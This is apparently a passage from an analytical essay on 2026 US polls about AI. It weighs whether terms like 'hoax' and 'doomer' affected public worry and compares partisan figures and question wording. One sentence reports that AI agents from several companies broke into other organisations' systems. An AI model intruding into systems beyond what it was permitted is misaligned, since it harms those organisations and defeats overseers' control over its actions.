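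Americans were worried about AI while the labels were in wide use. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five national polls, four of them from the weeks after Trump called the danger a hoax:

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
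| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | Companies should slow down or stop | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | Companies should slow down or stop until someone can evaluate safety | 77% | not published | not published |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |

The Fox News and Economist polls covered registered voters, and the others covered all adults. Wording probably explains much of the range from 55% to 77%. The lowest and highest figures come from polls less than two weeks apart, and Quinnipiac's question mentioned safety, which gave people a reason for caution.

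Some of this concern is about jobs rather than extinction. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to want the government to prioritise human control of AI. Only 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of the issue, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job.

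These polls show that the public was still concerned despite the labels, but they don't show whether the labels had any effect. AP-NORC found that 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Without words like "hoax" or "doomer", that share might have been higher, say 74%, if the labels had reassured people, or lower if the labels had annoyed people and made them more worried.

Other events were also raising concern at the time. AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems, and industry leaders were asking for a slower pace. Many respondents may never have heard the word "doomer". Even if a poll asked about the word and found that people who use it are less worried, that wouldn't show that the word reduces worry, since they may use it because they were already less worried.

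The party figures hint that Trump's talk of a hoax affected opinion, but the evidence is weak. The share of Democrats who thought AI was moving too fast rose from 64% in the Fox News poll in January to 76% in the AP-NORC poll in September, while the share of Republicans stayed at 54%. Trump's talk might have reassured Republicans during an alarming summer or made Democrats more worried. But the two pollsters asked different questions of different groups, and Republican answers ranged from 41% to 59% across polls within three weeks that autumn, so the 12-point rise among Democrats could easily come from the wording.
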